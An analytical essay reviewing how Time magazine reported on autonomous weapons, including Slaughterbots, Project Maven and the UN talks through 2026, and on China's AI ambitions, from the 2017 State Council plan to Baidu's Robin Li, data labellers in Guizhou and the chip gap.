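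### Mistakes nobody can explain

Perrigo also reported worries that would remain even if every army obeyed the law. Programmers often can't say why a neural network gives a particular answer, and skewed training examples will skew its errors. Elke Schwarz, an academic who studies the ethics of military technology, told him that people wrongly assume a decision becomes neutral once a machine makes it. She also asked who would be responsible if a weapon misidentified a face and killed the wrong person.

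The usual military answer is that the commander who launched the weapon is responsible. This works when the commander was reckless, but less well when the commander followed the rules, the programmers tested the software and the network still failed in a way none of them could have predicted. Courts usually want proof of intent or recklessness to convict anyone of a war crime, and here there may be neither. Human soldiers also kill people by mistake without anyone going to prison, so the difference may be smaller than Schwarz implied. Software adds one danger that a single soldier does not, because every copy can make the same mistake.

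### "Slaughterbots"

Perrigo spent two paragraphs near the end on *Slaughterbots*, a short film that spread quickly online in November 2017. In it, an executive shows an audience tiny drones that recognise faces and kill, and terrorists later get hold of them. Perrigo called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, the film's "creator". Russell worked on the film and speaks at the end of it, but Stewart Sugg directed it, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, produced and released it. Perrigo should have told readers that an advocacy group had timed the film's release for the day before the November talks.

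They would also have benefited from Scharre's opinion of the film. In December 2017 he argued in IEEE Spectrum that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. Russell and three colleagues published a reply the next month. Perrigo interviewed Scharre but quoted him only on definitions and bans, so the article included no criticism of the film.

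### The founders' letter and Project Maven

In his opening paragraph, Perrigo attributed the fear of a "third revolution in warfare" to many of the government experts arriving in Geneva. He did not mention that the founders of AI and robotics companies had used the phrase in an open letter to the UN in August 2017, which Conn (2017) reported for the Future of Life Institute in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots*. Musk and DeepMind's Hassabis both signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute (2017) counted 116 signatories from 26 countries and named Toby Walsh, the Sydney professor who had called Musk alarmist a month earlier, as a key organiser.

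No Time report on the letter turned up, but Fortune covered it the same day. Morris (2017) noted that the press release called for a ban while the letter was "more circumspect", though Fortune's headline, *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, followed the press release. Most of the dangers the letter described came from people. According to DW, it warned that despots and terrorists might use such weapons against innocent populations and that hackers might take them over.

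According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring deep learning into military intelligence. Google signed a contract that September to help analyse drone footage. The software picked out objects in video, and people decided what to do about them. "This is not machines taking over," the general in charge said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Maven would therefore have been legal under Sharkey's ban, but it raised a different problem, because a person who picks targets from what the software has flagged depends on it to have flagged the right things.

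Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven. The New York Times published that story five days before Perrigo's article, which doesn't mention it, and none of the other Time articles found covers Maven. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Google told staff in June it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) added that the company had not ruled out other military AI work. Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026, and Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that its employees now had little leverage.

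Time had approached the subject more speculatively in January 2016, when it helped organise a debate at Davos. The programme for the World Economic Forum's *What If* (2016) asked what would happen if autonomous weapons replaced "both soldiers and generals", and Time polled its readers on how AI would change war. The 2017 special edition included a chapter called "Machines in the Military". In his 2018 article, Perrigo presented the danger mainly as governments racing to use these weapons and terrorists getting hold of them. The machines he described make mistakes, but they don't escape human control or form their own plans.

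### The talks in 2026

The talks were still going in November 2026, when the Convention's 128 members gave their experts two more years to draft an agreement. They left open whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the US preferred voluntary ones and Russia said existing law was enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that any single country can block a deal, which Time's article had not mentioned.

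## How Time reported China's AI ambitions

Sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030. Time wrote about China's ambitions several times over the next year and a half, usually describing them as part of a race with the United States.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Four specialists in Chinese technology policy published an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), twelve days later. The plan has three stages, each with targets for the size of the "core" AI industry and of related industries.

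| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

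China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said that the country lacked major original results and lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips. It listed "massive data resources" and a huge demand for applications among China's advantages.

They told officials to watch AI's effect on jobs first and on social ethics in the longer term, and to retrain people whose simple, repetitive work AI takes over. They also wanted a code of conduct for AI product designers, laws on who is liable for harm, and tests of how risky and interpretable a system is. China was to have its first AI laws and a way to assess safety by 2025.

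The document also called for civilian and military researchers to share AI technology, and for the army to use it in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. The police would get video analysis, biometric identification and systems for "early warning and control". One passage described future AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time to keep society stable.

Searches found no July 2017 Time article on the plan, but did find two later ones that mention it, from January 2018 and February 2019. Both gave the 2030 goal and a value of $148 billion for the core industry, which is a trillion yuan at the 2017 exchange rate, according to The Diplomat's *China Vows to Become an Artificial Intelligence World Leader* (2017). The 2019 article left out the plan's most reassuring passages, on ethics, safety and retraining, and some of its most worrying, on the army. Two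 published summaries of the 2018 article don't mention these passages either.

Time also used a strong translation of the goal, "premier global AI innovation center". The adjective in the original, *zhuyao*, can mean "primary" or merely "major", the word used in Pandaily's *Robin Li* (2018). Chinese also has no word for "a" or "the", so the goal could have been to become one of several major centres. The ambition is still clear, since the drafters also wrote of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

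The translators disagreed about how to read the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of Leiden compared it to a list for Santa. He thought the drafters included some items only to soothe rival ministries, and that their main worries were domestic, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Elsa Kania took the competition with America more seriously and thought China might come out ahead. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to do most of the leading, with or without a government plan.

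### "The space race of the 21st century"

In November 2017 Time printed "China won" on its cover in English and Chinese, according to *Author of 'China won' Ian Bremmer*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, was more careful inside the magazine, writing in *How China's Economy Is Poised to Win the Future* that China was "not guaranteed to win the future". A companion piece, *These 5 Facts Explain Why China Is Pulling Ahead of the West*, gives "Hardly" as the answer to whether China will win in the long run.

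Bremmer gave AI one paragraph, calling it "the space race of the 21st century". He argued that the biggest breakthroughs would take the kind of planning and money that America once put into the atom bomb and the moon landings. In his view, American companies would have the advantage if progress came from trying many things at once, and China would if it came from long commitment to a single goal. He concluded that Washington was "not in the race".

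Bremmer's condition was a good one, but he didn't say which case was more likely. Creemers had already explained in August that the Chinese plan was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of goals rather than a single clear one. Bremmer did not mention the plan, although Triolo, one of its translators, worked at his firm. American companies went on to build GPT-2 and ChatGPT by experiment and largely with private money, the case in which Bremmer had expected them to do well.

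His account of surveillance was about social credit, a government scheme for rating how trustworthy people are. He said a bad score "could put you in jail". The State Council's 2014 outline for the scheme did not give every citizen a score. His one example of daily use was a dating site, and the scores there came from a private affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The AI plan would have been better evidence, since intelligent monitoring is an explicit goal in its section on public security.

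### Robin Li and the argument from data

Two months later Time's Asia edition put Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, China's largest search engine, on its cover as "The Innovator". The headline inside was "Baidu's Robin Li is Helping China Win the 21st Century". Yao (2018) summarised the profile for the state-owned China Daily in *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'*. Li was the first Chinese internet entrepreneur on the cover, and Pandaily gave Baidu's public relations team part of the credit.

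According to Yao, Li thought Baidu could use China's unmatched scale to dominate the world market for AI, because algorithms improve when trained on more data. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, argued this more fully in a talk reported by Stanford Engineering. Lee said that the last big breakthrough, deep learning, was nine years old and that engineers everywhere now understood it. He said most applications no longer needed the very best researchers, so the country with the most data and the fastest builders would gain on the one with the best scientists.

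More data does help, and in December 2017, a month before the cover, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's research laboratory measured by how much. In translation, speech recognition and other tasks, error fell in proportion to m^−β, where m is the number of training examples and β was between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and four times the data would multiply the error by between 0.62 (4^−0.35) and 0.91 (4^−0.07). That is a real advantage, but a rival with a better method could cancel it. The researchers also found that the network has to grow along with the data, which takes more computing power.

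Much of the data is also useful only where it comes from, so China's scale was a stronger reason to expect its companies to succeed at home than to expect China to lead the world this century. Triolo and Webster had pointed out that a company with the world's best language software for Chinese speakers can't simply sell it in other languages, and that driverless cars need detailed local maps.

When Time asked Li about censorship, he said Google had left China mainly because Baidu was taking its customers, according to Pandaily. Google's own explanation in 2010 was that hackers had targeted the email accounts of human rights activists and that it would no longer censor its results. Li responded to the warnings from Musk and Hawking by saying that people had learned to control nuclear weapons. That comparison doesn't support his case much, because control of nuclear weapons has depended on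 treaties and inspections, and nothing like them existed for AI.

### The labellers of Guizhou

Time's *'AI Farms' Are at the Forefront of China's Global Ambitions*, from February 2019, is the best of the early China articles. Charlie Campbell went to Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in southwest China, and met Yin You, a 20-year-old student who spent eight hours a day marking buses, pavements and pedestrians in photographs.

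This work supplies the right answers that deep learning needs. Suppose a driving program gives a 30% chance that part of a picture contains a bus. Yin has marked a bus there, so the training software adjusts the network's numbers to raise that figure. After enough corrections, the network can recognise buses that nobody has marked. For speech, Yin listened to garbled recordings and typed what the speaker meant. His employer, Mengdong Technology, needed two days to train a worker in basic tagging and a week for 3D images.

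Yin labelled about 300 pictures on an average day, and his record was 14,000 cars in one shift. At that rate of one car every two seconds, he had little time to be careful, and a network trained on mislabelled pictures learns the mistakes.

Mengdong's chief executive, Sheng Hua, compared China's data to the Middle East's oil. His project manager said Chinese labour cost a tenth of what foreign competitors paid and that America could not compete. Yin earned about $450 a month, or roughly $2.60 an hour if he worked a five-day week. But American companies can also hire workers abroad. In January 2023 Perrigo reported in Time that workers in Kenya had labelled abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, for less than $2 an hour.

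Labels also proved less important than they seemed in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same month as Campbell's article. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in web pages, so the text itself supplied the right answers and nobody had to label it.

Campbell called Yin "a foot soldier" in China's rise to superpower status and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He dated the AI plan to "last year", though it was from 2017. He reported that some experts thought China overrated the importance of sheer data volume and that Silicon Valley still had the best algorithms. But he countered that the Chinese government was supporting AI with "plenty of hard cash", and added that Chinese companies had received nearly half the world's AI start-up funding in 2017. That figure includes private investors' money, so it doesn't show how much the state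 spent.

The article's details don't fit the idea of a state-run race very well. Mengdong, a Beijing company working for Baidu, Alibaba and the retailer JD.com, had come to Guizhou for cheap land and labour. Yin's parents were migrant workers on farms, building sites and assembly lines, and he took the job because it was clean, steady and better paid than factory work. "Today, I'm a migrant worker in AI," he joked. The state paid for scholarships at the college next door, and Yin said that China could not grow strong in AI without people like him. But the orders came from companies that wanted better products. *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise noted that private efforts had come before the government's support.

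The surveillance in the article is mostly old-fashioned. One Mengdong employee watched social media for complaints about clients and, with colleagues, buried them under praise. Campbell cited an academic estimate that the Chinese government was behind 448 million social media comments a year, and wrote that AI's potential for this kind of propaganda was "huge". He was probably right, but people were writing the comments he described. Yin and his colleagues also helped to improve facial recognition, but the article did not discuss what the police might do with it.

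### Where the data argument failed

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a hard test for Li's argument. Baidu had about 80% of the Chinese search market and years of its users' data. But according to Time's 2023 profile of Li, it did not open its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public until 31 August that year. Contrary to what Lee expected, there had been a breakthrough, and it came from American laboratories.

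Chinese companies then closed much of the distance. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) dated the change to January 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to ChatGPT and said it had needed only a fraction of the usual chips, a claim that others disputed. Campbell attributed China's strength to its engineers, low costs and state support. He also interviewed Zhu Song-chun, who left a professorship in Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020 and thinks that learning from big data will never produce real intelligence. Zhu was too dismissive of what such models can do, but his view shows that at least one leading Chinese scientist with state backing doubted the reliance on data.

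Campbell reported that China's core AI industry was worth $160 billion to $170 billion in 2025. At the exchange rate he used elsewhere in the article, that is 1.1 to 1.2 trillion yuan, so the industry passed the plan's 2030 target, which Time had twice reported as a distant ambition, five years early. However, the definition of "core industry" can vary, and a large industry may still be behind the best one.

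Chips, which the plan's drafters had listed as a weakness in 2017, remained one. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, Li told Campbell (2026) that China was "two, three generations behind the U.S." in AI chips, though not far behind in models. According to Campbell, Huawei's Ascend 910C chip had about 76% of the processing power of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, and two thirds of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. These figures don't measure either country's total computing power. Li said that the lack of the most advanced chips had forced Chinese companies to make their models more efficient.

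Li still thought China's size was an advantage, but by then his reason was that its factories and cities had so many problems for AI to solve. He also still expected AI to create work, and his example was data labelling, for which Baidu had helped cities set up centres that employed thousands. Those jobs may not last, because labelling is itself routine and repetitive.

### Still a race

Time described China as "Poised to Win the Future" in the headline of Bremmer's 2017 article, and wrote that it "May Now Win the Future" in the headline of Campbell's 2026 article. By then, the criterion for winning had changed. Bremmer had focused on the biggest breakthroughs and Sheng on data, while Campbell wrote that real-world adoption might decide the outcome.

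The Chinese and American governments also treated AI as a race. China's plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims for a "first-mover advantage", and the American government restricted China's access to advanced chips. By 2026 Time was questioning whether it was useful to describe AI this way. When Campbell asked Li about it, Li replied that Americans treated AI like the Manhattan Project while Chinese companies cared more about applications. Li had an interest in saying so, because Baidu is strongest in applications. But Zhu's state-sponsored institute had 300 researchers trying to build human-level AI.

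Campbell found that several of China's best-known AI entrepreneurs had trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which doesn't look like a race between China and the United States.
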